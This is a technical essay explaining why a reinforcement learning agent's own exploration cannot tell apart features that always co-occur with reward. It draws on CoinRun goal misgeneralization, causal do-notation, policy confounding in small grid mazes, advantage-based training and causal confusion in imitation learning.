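# Why an agent's own exploration cannot separate features that always occur with reward

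## What an agent can and cannot vary by acting

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trying things and collecting numerical rewards. Whatever the agent acts on is its environment. A designer chooses the rewards so that collecting them amounts to doing what the designer wants, called the intended goal. Much of machine learning starts from a fixed set of examples, but a reinforcement learning agent produces its own data because its actions determine which situations it sees.

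An agent chooses its actions, but it does not build its environment. Suppose reward only arrives when two features are present together, such as a coin and the wall behind it. The agent can learn to collect the reward every time, but its data will not show which feature the designer meant to reward. Nobody notices the problem while the two features stay together. Once the agent works somewhere they appear separately, it has to favour one, and it may favour the wall even if the designer meant to reward the coin.

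### Actions, rewards and exploration

At each discrete step, the agent receives the state of the environment, or an observation of it such as the picture on a screen, and picks an action. It then receives a reward, which is a single number, and a new state. The agent picks actions according to its policy, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines in the usual way as a mapping from states to actions. A deterministic policy gives one action for each state, a = π(s), while a stochastic policy gives a probability π(a | s) for each action a in state s. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the ordered record of states, actions and rewards, and the agent learns from such records.

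Training aims at the highest expected return, which is the sum of the rewards with later ones discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher γ gives distant rewards more weight. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) uses a γ of 0.999 for a game whose levels take an optimal player between 50 and 500 steps. At that setting, a reward 50 steps away keeps about 95% of its value, and one 500 steps away keeps about 61%.

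At the start the agent does not know which actions lead to reward, so it has to explore by taking varied actions and learning what follows from them. Cobbe and colleagues tried two simple ways to force this. The ε-greedy rule replaces the agent's preferred action with a random one with a small probability ε at each step. An entropy bonus is a term in the training objective that favours policies whose action probabilities stay spread out.

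Exploration changes which states appear in the data and how often. Imagine a maze with a fork, where both passages lead to a piece of cheese but only the left one has a blue floor. An agent that always turns left will always cross blue floor before reaching cheese. This correlation is policy-induced, and a few random turns to the right will break it. If both passages have blue floors, the agent will cross blue floor before reaching cheese whichever way it turns, so the correlation is environment-fixed.

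Researchers usually draw the line between agent and environment at the limit of the agent's control, not the limit of its knowledge. An agent could know the maze perfectly, including its floor colours, and still have no action that changes them.

### Observing a variable and setting it

Random turns break the first correlation in the maze because they are interventions. To intervene on a variable is to set its value from outside, so that its usual causes no longer affect it. Observing the same value without setting it can lead to different conclusions, as a numerical example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) shows.

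A woman named Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days and cannot tell when. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9. On other days both probabilities are 0.1. Bananas have no effect on her migraines. Over 1,000 days, she would eat a banana on 180 of the 200 days with the deficiency and on 80 of the 800 without it. She would get a migraine on about 170 of these 260 banana days, or 65%, and on about 90 of the 740 days without a banana, or 12%. Anyone reading her diary would conclude that bananas cause her migraines and advise her to avoid them.

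Now let Cheryl flip a coin each morning and eat a banana on heads. The deficiency still comes on 20% of days, and it comes as often on heads as on tails. The chance of a migraine is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 either way. The standard notation, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, keeps the two cases apart by writing do(X = x) where someone sets X to x. With M for migraine and B for banana:

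The probability that M = 1 is about 0.65 when we observe B = 1, but 0.26 when we intervene to set B to either 1 or 0.

In a causal graph, where an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects, do(B = 1) deletes the arrows that point into B and no others.

Bananas and migraines are confounded in Cheryl's diary because a common cause makes them occur together, although neither causes the other. Woodward (2007) bases a definition of causation on the kind of test she ran. If X and Y would stay correlated under an intervention on X alone, then X causes Y. Bananas and migraines do not stay correlated under such an intervention.

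An intervention only reveals the effects of the variable that somebody sets. Cheryl's coin flips let her learn what bananas do, but they don't change her potassium level. However many mornings she spends on them, she will not learn whether the deficiency causes the migraine directly or through some other effect that always comes with it. To learn that, she would have to set a different variable.

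### CoinRun

The standard example of this problem in reinforcement learning is CoinRun, a platform game that Cobbe and colleagues, then at OpenAI, built to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left of the level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are obstacles, some of them moving, that kill the character on contact. The level ends when the character dies or takes the coin, or after 1,000 steps. The coin is the only source of reward.

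CoinRun later became part of Procgen, a suite of sixteen games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues presented as a test bed in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. In each game, the agent sees a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and chooses among 15 actions. A generator builds each level from a number called the seed, which determines the layout and where things appear. The rest of the game is deterministic, so the seed and the agent's actions fully determine a trajectory.

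In the 2018 experiments, one agent encountered roughly two million different levels. The platforms, pits and monsters varied, but the coin was at the far right of every level.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels like this, then put the coin in random places. The agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

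*CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, presents two reward functions that fit the training levels equally well. R, which the designer wrote, gives 1 when the agent first gets the coin, and R′ gives 1 when it first reaches the right-hand end. As long as the coin lies at the end, a trajectory that earns a reward under R earns the same reward at the same moment under R′.

The causal graph of the game is small enough to put into words.

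- From the seed, arrows run to the position of the coin and to the position of the end of the level. The generator places both.
- The seed also has an arrow to the agent's position, since the generator sets the starting point and the walls that limit movement.
- From the actions, an arrow runs to the agent's position.
- From the agent's position and from the coin's position, arrows run to the reward, which arrives when the two positions meet.

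In the causal diagram, the arrow to the reward starts at the coin, not at the end of the level. A learner that knew only the training data could start the arrow at the end of the level instead and still predict every reward correctly, because the coin and the end of the level always occur together in that data.

The agent controls its position through its actions. In ordinary play those actions depend on what it sees. Choosing an action at random removes that dependence, just as Cheryl's coin flip removed the link between her potassium and her breakfast. Exploration is therefore an intervention, do(action = a), which affects where the character stands and whether it receives reward. The agent can stay near the start, jump into a pit or go straight to the end, in any proportions. But this only varies whether it is at both the coin and the end, or at neither.

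The generator sets the positions of the coin and the end of the level. None of the agent's 15 actions can change them, so the agent can't perform an intervention such as do(coin position = halfway). It also can't take the coin and then explore the end of the level without it, because taking the coin ends the level. The generator confounds the coin with the end much as the deficiency confounded bananas with migraines, but Cheryl, unlike the agent, could set one of her two variables directly.

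### When the agent learns the wrong goal

The CoinRun agents showed goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a proxy goal, one that called for the same or nearly the same behaviour in training. Their skills carried over, unlike those of an agent that falls into the first pit of an unfamiliar level. Videos on the companion page to *Goal Misgeneralization*, a DeepMind paper, show one CoinRun agent dodging monsters and obstacles to the end of the level, where it stays until time runs out, scoring zero.

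The definition of goal misgeneralization needs a criterion for competence to be useful. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory. One is that an agent pursuing some reward function produced it, and the other is that a "device", a fixed rule with no aim, did. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward in the new environment is low and the agent explanation makes the observed trajectories more probable on average than the device explanation does. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and they carried it out only in a small grid world.

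In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues define the failure for any learning system, whether or not it uses reinforcement learning. The system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, at least after a little tuning, but behave there in a way that fits some other goal. Neither definition requires the system to represent a goal internally or want anything. Shah and colleagues also stress that the failure can occur even when the designer has specified the reward correctly. In CoinRun, for example, the designer correctly rewards the agent only for getting the coin.

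Regret can be used to identify levels that could have prevented the failure. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) treat an environment as a collection of levels, with a training distribution that sets how often the agent meets each one. A policy's regret in a level is the gap between the best return possible there and the return the policy earns. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one, so an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly has no regret. All the CoinRun training levels are non-distinguishing. If the coin were instead on a ledge that a good player reaches in 200 steps, with a reward of 10, as in Langosco and colleagues' version, and a discount factor γ of 0.999, the best return would be about 8.2. A policy that runs underneath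 the ledge to the end of the level would earn nothing, so its regret would also be about 8.2.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify levels by behaviour, but two goals can produce different rewards even when they call for the same behaviour. Suppose the cheese in a mouse's maze usually lies in the corner, and we move it into the only passage that leads there. A mouse heading for the corner still reaches the cheese as early as possible, so the level is non-distinguishing in their sense. But the reward now arrives well before the mouse reaches the corner, so a learner that tracked where it was rewarded could tell that the reward came from the cheese. It makes sense to count a level as distinguishing if the two goals call for different behaviour or if they only produce different rewards.

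Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training can include distinguishing levels once they have been identified. If every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, they write, other assumptions may be necessary. An agent in the original CoinRun is in that position. It can move its character wherever the level allows, but the coin is always at the end of the level. Data that show the coin and the end of the level apart would have to come from outside the agent's exploration of these levels.

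## The view that learning from one's own actions is already causal

Cheryl's diary was misleading because her potassium level affected both her breakfast and her migraines. Some researchers argue that a reinforcement learning agent doesn't have this problem. It chooses its own actions using information it can observe, so no hidden factor can affect both the action and the reward. On this view, what the agent learns about rewards from its own experience is already knowledge of cause and effect.

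This view fits how researchers who study causation classify reinforcement learning. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) distinguishes seeing (observing a variable), doing (setting it), and imagining what would have happened if someone had acted differently. It treats working out the effects of actions as part of doing and describes it as typical of reinforcement learning.

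*When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (Schulte and Poupart, 2025) makes the strongest case for the view because it proves a version of it.

### The theorem

The theorem concerns two policies. The behavioural policy collects the data, and the agent builds the learned policy from that data. They can differ, as when an agent explores with random moves that it will later drop. If the learner can see everything that the behavioural policy responds to, then:

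P(reward | state, action) = P(reward | state, do(action))

"State" here means whatever the learner observes. The left side is how often a reward follows when the agent takes the action in that state, and the right side is how often it would follow if someone forced the action. The same equality holds for the next state and for the expected return after taking an action in a given state. Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the left side, so they learn causal effects without a special causal method.

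The proof rests on a lemma about causal graphs, in which the parents of a variable are its direct causes. Let A be the action, Y an outcome, and X a set of observed variables that includes all the parents of A. Then P(Y | X, A = a) equals P(Y | X, do(A = a)). In slides for a 2024 talk, Schulte and Poupart explain the intuition: if we already observe the parents and the child, it doesn't matter whether we cut the arrows between them.

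The derivation is short. In a causal graph, the probability of a complete set of values is a product with one factor for each variable, namely the probability of its value given its parents. The intervention do(A = a) removes the factor for A and leaves the others alone. So if v is a set of values for all the variables except A:

P(v, A = a) = P(v | do(A = a)) × P(A = a | parents of A)

To get P(Y | X, A = a), we sum the left side over all v that match the chosen values of Y and X, then divide by the sum over all v that match X alone. Since X includes the parents of A, their values are the same in every term of both sums. The last factor is therefore constant and cancels, leaving P(Y | X, do(A = a)).

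The policy's probability of an action can only cancel if it isn't zero. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2021) derives the same equality from Pearl's rules for do() and explicitly requires the policy to give every action some chance after every possible history. For example, an agent that never jumps learns nothing about jumping. The equality also concerns true probabilities, which an agent with narrow data may estimate badly.

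The lemma shows that Cheryl could have fixed her diary by taking a blood test every morning and writing down the result. She would have found migraines on 90% of the days with a deficiency and 10% of the other days, whether or not she ate a banana, and so would have drawn the same conclusion from her diary as from her coin flips.

### The player and the coach

Schulte and Poupart illustrate the theorem with an ice hockey example. A player is healthy half the time and close to the goal half the time, and the opposing goalie is healthy half the time. These three conditions are independent. The player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal. A shot from close range scores if the player is healthy and the goalie isn't.

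The Schulte and Poupart slides illustrate this with an invented story about a real coach, Rick Tocchet of the Vancouver Canucks. He watches the Edmonton Oilers and sees them score on half of their shots from close to the goal. He tells his own players to shoot whenever they get close, but they score only a quarter of the time, so he concludes that his players must be worse.

Tocchet's players may be just as good as the Oilers. When a player is close to the goal, the four combinations of his health and the goalie's health are equally likely, and a shot scores in only one of them. The Oilers shoot only in the two combinations where the player is healthy, so they score half the time. The Canucks now shoot in all four. Tocchet estimated P(score | close, shoot), which is 1/2, but he needed P(score | close, do(shoot)), which is 1/4.

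The player knows more than the coach. For someone who can see that the player is healthy and close to the goal, the chance of scoring is 1/2 whether the player chooses to shoot or is ordered to. The chances are equal because we have already taken into account the player's health, which is a cause of the decision to shoot.

An agent that explores for itself is in the player's position. Its program computes each action from its inputs and perhaps a random number. The random number is a hidden cause of the action, but it does no harm because it affects nothing else.

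The agent also doesn't have to see the whole environment to learn the effects of its actions. Gasse and colleagues describe a door with two buttons and a light that is red 60% of the time and green otherwise. Button A opens the door when the light is red, and button B when it is green. A colour-blind agent that tries both buttons will find that A works 60% of the time and B 40%. These are the true effects of pressing them without knowing the colour. If the agent instead watched somebody who could see the light and always pressed the right button, it would see both buttons work every time they were pressed.

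The view assumes that an agent has access to the causes of its own actions, and people often don't. A drunk gambler may choose a risky bet because he is drunk, without realising why it appeals to him. Bareinboim and colleagues develop methods for agents with such biases that take the agent's first intention into account before it acts. Hidden causes are less of a worry for a computer program, since its code determines which inputs can affect its actions.

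### "What if" and hindsight

The theorem also covers some questions about actions the agent didn't take, such as what reward another action would probably have brought. If the agent's observations include every cause of its choice that also affects anything else, the choice gives no further information about the hidden parts of the environment. The answer is then the ordinary conditional probability P(reward | state, other action).

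If the coach sees a player close to the goal hold back, he can infer that the player is unwell and that a shot would have had no chance of scoring. For the coach, the probability that a close-range shot scores is 1/2 if he sees the player shoot, 1/4 if he orders the shot, and 0 if he asks what would have happened had a player who held back taken the shot.

Schulte and Poupart exclude questions that condition on an outcome already seen, which they call hindsight counterfactuals. Suppose a healthy player close to the goal passes instead of shooting, and the team scores a moment later. We can infer from the goal that the goalie was unwell, so a shot would certainly have scored. Without knowing about the goal, we would put the chance at 1/2. The two probabilities differ even for an agent that sees every cause of its own actions. Schulte and Poupart doubt that hindsight is much use for choosing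 actions, since the outcome isn't known yet, but they mention a proposal to use it to generate extra training data.

Schulte and Poupart changed the condition of the theorem between 2024 and 2025. In the slides, they ask whether the learner and the behavioural policy have the same observations. They conclude that P(reward | state, action) and P(reward | state, do(action)) can differ only when an agent learns from a fixed record of another policy's behaviour and part of the state is hidden from the agent. In the 2025 paper, they ask instead whether the learner could execute the behavioural policy itself, which requires it to see everything the policy uses but allows it to see more.

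A team doctor who knows the health of both the player and the goalie would fail the 2024 test because she sees more than the player does, but she would pass the 2025 test. The newer condition fits the proof better, since the lemma only requires X to include the parents of the action. The 2025 paper also gives imitation learning as an example that fails when the demonstrator sees more than the imitator. An agent that explores for itself, such as the CoinRun agent, passes both tests.

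### The effect of an action and the effect of a feature

The CoinRun agent can learn the true effects of its actions. When it jumps at a certain point in a level and a reward follows, a forced jump at the same point would have brought the same reward. The theorem holds here, but it does not establish which feature the agent will pursue when the coin is somewhere else, which is what the designer wants to know.

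Suppose we leave the end of the level where it is and put the coin halfway along. The character runs past the coin without touching it and reaches the end. Will there be a reward? In Pearl's notation, we are asking for:

P(reward | character at the end, coin untouched, do(coin position = halfway))

Here do() applies to the position of the coin, which the notation allows. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) defines interventions on any set of variables in a causal graph. But Schulte and Poupart's theorem puts only the action inside do(), and their "what if" questions also vary only the action.

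In CoinRun, the reward function R rewards getting the coin, and R′ rewards reaching the right-hand end. In every training level, both give the same P(reward | state, do(action)) for every state and action the agent can try. The theorem holds whether the reward is R or R′. But if the character reaches the end without the coin, R gives 0 and R′ gives 1.

The lemma doesn't help if we apply it to the coin's position instead of the action. The position has one parent, the seed, which the agent can't see. Even if the agent could see the seed, the factor that has to cancel would be P(coin position = halfway | seed), which is zero for every training level. The agent can keep the corresponding factor for actions positive by adding a little randomness to its policy, but only the generator can make the coin's factor positive.

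If an agent has an action that sets a feature directly, the action and the feature have the same effect. *Towards intervention-centric causal reasoning in learning agents* (2020) describes agents that learned the causal structure of a very simple system through their own interventions, after a few thousand trials. This relied on the assumption that each action directly manipulated one of the underlying causal variables. To meet that assumption in CoinRun, the agent would need another action, beyond its existing fifteen, that moves the coin.

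### When the agent doesn't need to know

Defenders of the view have a good reply, which is that the agent may never need to know what would happen if the coin moved. If it only plays levels from the generator that produced its training levels, the coin will be at the end of every one. How well a policy does then depends only on what its actions do in such levels, which the agent can learn, by the theorem. An agent that always runs to the end gets the coin every time, so it has no regret under either R or R′, and the designer loses nothing if it pursues the wrong one.

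This reply holds as long as whatever ties the two features together in training still ties them together in use, even if the levels are new. It also holds for a program that plays Go, since its opponents will use the same board and rules as in training.

It may even extend to an agent that receives new tasks, as long as the environment stays the same. *General agents contain world models* (2025) concludes that coping with changed environments requires strictly more knowledge of the environment than coping with new tasks.

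The reply fails if somebody changes the environment in a way that separates the features. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, they intervened on its position, and their agents' knowledge of actions in the old levels was no longer enough. Richens and Everitt treat such changes as interventions on the environment's variables, and give the example of moving objects in reinforcement learning environments. They prove that an agent that keeps its regret low across a large enough set of these changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. If the agent always chooses optimally, the model is exact.

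Richens and Everitt's proof recovers the causal model from the agent's choices. It applies mixtures of interventions to the environment and finds the mixtures at which the agent's best decision switches. These switching points determine both the arrows of the graph and the probabilities attached to them. They also show that an agent with a good causal model can work out a good policy after the environment changes.

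This result supports the distinction between actions and features, but it doesn't apply directly to CoinRun. It covers tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, such as labelling an image, whereas the CoinRun agent's actions move its character. Richens and Everitt also assume that the utility function (here, the reward function) is known, but in CoinRun the reward function is what is in doubt.

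Knowing that the environment might change isn't enough either. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) presents a method for planning when an agent is unsure which version of an environment it is in. The method represents the state as separate variables, treats each change as an intervention on a causal model, and tracks which versions are likely. A CoinRun agent that planned this way could allow for the coin being halfway along the level, but it would still need to know whether to go to the coin or to the end.

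A defender could accept all this and say that such changes will be rare. Suppose one level in a hundred has the coin on the ledge described earlier, where the agent loses a return of about 8.2 by running past it. Its average loss would then be about 0.08 per level, which the game's designer might well accept. But this calculation depends on how often the coin will move and how much return the agent can lose by missing it, and the agent can't estimate either from levels in which the coin never moves.

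## The view that the remedy is broader exploration

A different response is that agents confuse features because they explore too little. An agent that keeps doing the same few things will keep seeing the same features together, even if they are unrelated. If it behaved in more varied ways, it would see them separately and could learn which one brings the reward. On this view, the designer should change how the agent explores, not the environment.

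In *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration*, Lyle, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argued that broader exploration is the remedy for causal confusion in agents that learn online, from their own actions as they go. A causally confused learner relies on features that accompany the right action or the reward without causing it. Researchers had studied this mostly in learners that copy somebody else's behaviour or can't see a common cause. Lyle and colleagues found it in online learning too, when the policy that collected the data explored too little.

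Some of the algorithms that failed have a mathematical guarantee, called PAC-MDP, that the agent will very probably fall well short of the best policy on only a limited number of steps. This limits how much reward the agent loses in training, but the agent can still learn a policy that relies on a correlation found only in training. According to *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration*, even a mild change in conditions can then cause catastrophic failure.

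*Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Gupta, Rudner and colleagues, 2023) describes and extends a small traffic world from Lyle's work. The agent queues behind other vehicles at a traffic light and has to cross to reach its goal. Stopping whenever the vehicle ahead stops works nearly every time, so the agent can do well without learning what a red light means. It may then drive through a red light when it is first in the queue.

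Lyle and colleagues propose an exploration strategy that tests causal hypotheses. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, describe it as forcing the agent to visit states that challenge the correlations it may have learned. In the traffic world, one such state is a red light with no vehicle in front, which an agent could reach by hanging back until the others have gone. Random moves might get it there eventually, but a strategy that looks for such states should need fewer attempts. Lyle and colleagues report that their strategy avoided causal confusion better than the best existing methods on a range of tasks. Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, had already designed a reward that encourages an agent to intervene in ways that expose errors in its causal model.

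Gupta and colleagues studied agents that can't explore because they learn from a fixed set of recordings. Only a couple of the 7,000 recorded traffic episodes show the light turning red with the agent at the front. The researchers also added a tile that flashes yellow whenever the vehicle ahead can't move. Obeying the tile gives the best action in 98% of the data. An agent that drew its training examples evenly from the recordings still learned to watch the light, but it needed four times as many training steps as an agent that never saw the tile. The delay almost disappeared when the researchers drew more of the examples on which the agent was uncertain or made large errors.

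In a car-racing game, agents trained on 70% of the recordings, with a focus on unusual cases, scored higher than agents that sampled evenly from all the recordings. How often an agent trained on the unusual cases mattered most, and more recordings with the same imbalance would probably not have helped much. An agent that explores can also produce unusual cases itself.

### The Frozen T-Maze

Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2024) explain in *Bad Habits* how an agent's own behaviour can create a misleading correlation. They call this policy confounding. Their main example is the Frozen T-Maze, a small grid with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end.

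Each episode begins with a green or purple signal in the starting cell. The agent receives +1 for reaching the goal of the same colour and −1 for reaching the other one. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward, so shorter routes score higher. The agent always sees its location, but it sees the signal only at the start and has to remember it.

While the agent is still exploring, it may be anywhere in the maze after either signal. Its location doesn't reliably indicate which goal is correct, so it needs to remember the colour. As training goes on, the step penalty pushes it towards the shortest routes. Suppose it settles on going up immediately after a green signal and down after a purple one, then straight to the matching goal. It then takes the upper route only in episodes with a green signal. It can forget the colour after the first step and still choose the correct goal every time, because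 its location now indicates the colour.

This works only if the two routes don't overlap. The maze has other optimal routes, and an agent whose green and purple routes shared a cell would still need the signal in that cell.

Suau and colleagues looked for this change inside trained networks. They gave a network the same series of observations twice, switching the colour of the signal the second time, and measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the switch changed the probabilities a great deal in the upper right of the maze, where the agent has to choose a goal. By 100,000 steps, it hardly changed them anywhere except the starting cell. The agent had learned to use the signal near the goals and then stopped using it.

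To test the agents, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze. An agent that steps on the ice in the upper row slides to the lower row, and vice versa. After a green signal, the agent may therefore end up on the route it has only used after a purple one, where it can no longer pick the correct goal. Average returns in the icy maze were well below those in the original.

The ice takes the agent only where it could have gone in the original maze by moving down twice from the upper row or up twice from the lower one. Suau and colleagues therefore call this a failure of out-of-trajectory generalization, meaning that the agent can't cope with a different path through the same environment.

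### Sufficient under one policy

A state representation Φ keeps some of the observed variables and drops the rest. In the T-Maze, one representation keeps the signal and the current location, and a smaller one keeps only the location. A representation is Markov if the variables it keeps are enough to predict the reward and what comes next. For every state s, action a and next state s′:

R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a) and P(Φ(s′) | s, a) = P(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a)

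Suau and colleagues call a representation π-Markov if these equations hold for the states that policy π visits and the actions it takes there, even if they fail elsewhere. The signal and location together are Markov. Location alone is π-Markov after the first step if π is the settled policy described above, but it isn't Markov.

The formal definition of policy confounding uses Pearl's do(). A policy π confounds a representation if, for some state and action:

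R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

The same kind of inequality for what comes next also counts. The left side covers the states that π visits. The right side covers every state that fits the values somebody sets for the variables in Φ(s), including states π never reaches. An agent that follows the settled policy and arrives at the green goal always gets +1. If we place an agent at the green goal, it gets +1 or −1, depending on a signal that its location no longer reveals.

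Suau and colleagues prove by contradiction that if a π-Markov representation uses fewer variables than a minimal Markov one, the policy has confounded it. Without confounding, the smaller representation would predict correctly in every state consistent with its variables, including states the policy never visits, so it would be Markov. That is impossible, because no variable can be removed from a minimal Markov representation.

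A policy can also make an irrelevant variable useful. In another of their examples, an agent walks from a fixed start to a goal and sees both its location and a clock. Once the agent takes the same route every time, the time determines its location, so it can choose its actions by the clock alone. Relying on the clock fails as soon as something delays the agent by a step.

This is consistent with Schulte and Poupart's theorem about the effects of actions, which covers only actions that the policy has some chance of taking. A settled agent never steps down from the upper row after a green signal, so its recent data don't show what happens when it does, though it could get that data at any time by stepping down.

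### Keeping the agent's experience varied

Every remedy that Suau and colleagues tried makes the training data more varied. They compared two algorithms, PPO and DQN. PPO is on-policy, which means it learns only from trajectories that its current policy produced. DQN is off-policy and learns from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that includes trajectories from earlier policies.

The experiments used three small environments, including Key2Door and Diversion. In Key2Door, the agent has to fetch a key from one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. In training it always starts near the key, so it already has the key whenever it gets close to the door. In the test, it starts near the door without the key. In Diversion, the agent can see which row and column it is in, but its best route in training stays in the top row, so it can learn to ignore the row. In the test, a diversion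 sign forces it to the bottom row.

PPO agents improved on the tests at first, then got worse as they settled on one route. DQN agents kept performing optimally in all three environments, long after they had found the best policy. In the T-Maze, a replay buffer of 100,000 steps was enough for this, but DQN's test performance also declined when the buffer held only the last 10,000 steps, because the early, varied experience had dropped out.

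Continued exploration could make up for a small buffer. The original DQN agents' rate of random actions fell from 1 to 0 over the first 20,000 steps. When Suau and colleagues kept the final rate at 0.1 in the T-Maze, the agents with the small buffer passed the test. PPO agents also stopped getting worse there when random actions replaced 20% of their choices.

These results support the view. The agents failed because they had stopped taking certain actions, and they recovered when they kept taking them occasionally. But Suau and colleagues don't present exploration as a complete remedy. Random actions can be dangerous outside a simulator, and enough of them can change which policy is best. For example, a shortcut along the edge of a cliff is a good route only if the agent never takes random steps.

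Noise also failed in Key2Door. Suau and colleagues don't explain why, but a later version of the task suggests a reason.

### The advantage function

The later version comes from Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, which examines a quantity that many on-policy algorithms already compute. Write Q(s, a) for the expected return after taking action a in state s, and V(s) for the expected return from s when the policy chooses the action. The advantage is the difference:

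A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An algorithm can use either the action value Q or the advantage A to decide how much to adjust the probability of each action. The average adjustment is the same, but the adjustments vary less with A. Suau argues that A also makes policy confounding less likely.

Imagine an agent that has begun to ignore whether it has the key. States with and without the key now look the same to it, so its estimate of V is an average over both. Let p be the probability of a particular state and action among all those that look the same, and let Q′ be the average Q of the others. Then V = pQ + (1 − p)Q′, and subtracting this from Q gives:

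A = (1 − p)(Q − Q′)

As a combination becomes more common, p approaches 1 and the combination's advantage shrinks towards zero. Rare combinations keep a large advantage if their returns differ from the rest.

In this version of Key2Door, the agent starts in cell 2, fetches the key to its left and then goes right to the door. It gets 1 at the door with the key and 0 without it, less 0.01 for each step. Suau calculated the advantages of going right from cell 6, next to the door, for an agent that takes the better of its two actions with different probabilities:

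| Chance of taking the better action | Visits to cell 6 with the key | Advantage with the key | Advantage without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

In every row, the corresponding Q values are 1 with the key and 0 without it. An algorithm that uses Q therefore reinforces "go right" at full strength on nearly every visit. One that uses the advantage updates very little except in the rare case, where it makes a large update.

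The table also shows how rarely an agent would reach the distinguishing case. To go straight from cell 2 to cell 6 without the key, it has to choose the worse direction four times in a row. If it chooses that direction a tenth of the time, the chance is one in 10,000. This is probably why noise wasn't enough in Key2Door. Exploration aimed at such cases, as Lyle and colleagues proposed, would help more than additional noise.

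In Suau's experiments with PPO and a simpler algorithm, REINFORCE, agents trained with the advantage did well in both the training and test versions of Key2Door, Diversion and the T-Maze, while agents trained with Q did badly on the tests. The advantage stopped helping when the program normalized it by rescaling the values in each batch of data to a standard range. Most versions of PPO do this by default, and Suau suspects that normalization explains PPO's poor results in the earlier paper. Larger batches helped the Q agents in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the T-Maze.

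In the T-Maze, the agents trained with the advantage kept using a variety of equally short routes, while the Q agents settled on one route for each colour. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more varied behaviour, and it is hard to tell how much comes from the weighting itself. Even a large weight has no effect on a case that never appears in the data. Suau makes no claim about more complex environments and says the advantage doesn't guarantee a causal representation.

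### The brake light

In imitation learning, a program learns a task from an expert's recorded demonstrations, so the narrow behaviour is the expert's rather than the program's own. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict the expert's action from what the expert could see at the time.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a network that learns to drive from camera images. The images show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is on during most of the braking, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until it brakes. A second network, trained on the same images with the dashboard covered, drives well.

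The first network's input shows the pedestrian as clearly as the driver saw them. The network does worse because it has more information, part of which is a consequence of the driver's previous action.

de Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in five standard tasks by adding the previous action to what the learner sees. In MountainCar, a car has to get up a hill, and in Hopper a simulated one-legged robot hops forward. The others were the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, where a small number on the screen showed the last action. The learners with this extra information either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or never caught up. In Pong, the learner with the number on its screen predicted the expert's moves better than the one without it, but it played worse.

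They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that was given the car's past positions predicted the demonstrator's actions better than one that wasn't. But when the two networks drove, the one with past positions covered about 145 units of distance, compared with 269 for the other, and had nearly twice as many collisions.

Closer analysis of the recordings doesn't solve the problem. One standard test checks whether a variable still helps predict the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. In MountainCar, two variables caused the expert's action and a third, the previous action, did not. All three were correlated with the expert's action, sharing 0.377, 0.707 and 0.654 bits of information with it. When de Haan and colleagues accounted for the previous state and action, these figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and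 0.027, which wrongly suggests that none was a cause. The test fails because the past almost completely determines the present in such a task. De Haan and colleagues conclude that the learner has to intervene.

### Testing subsets of features

Their method starts by training one network to act on any subset of the features. With n features there are 2ⁿ subsets, each a hypothesis about which features the expert responded to. For each training example, the program picks a random subset, hides the other features and gives the network a list of the hidden ones. The network learns to predict the expert's action from the remaining features. The trained network contains a separate policy for each subset, including one that uses the brake light and one that ignores it.

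All these policies come from the same demonstrations, so de Haan and colleagues need new data to choose among them. They get it in one of two ways.

The first is to run the policies. The program picks a subset, lets the corresponding policy act for an episode and records the total reward. It then fits a linear model that weights each feature based on how much including it seems to raise the reward. In the next round, the program is more likely to pick subsets with higher predicted rewards. The linear model means the program doesn't have to try every subset. There are only eight subsets in MountainCar, but more than a billion in Pong, where the learner uses 30 features.

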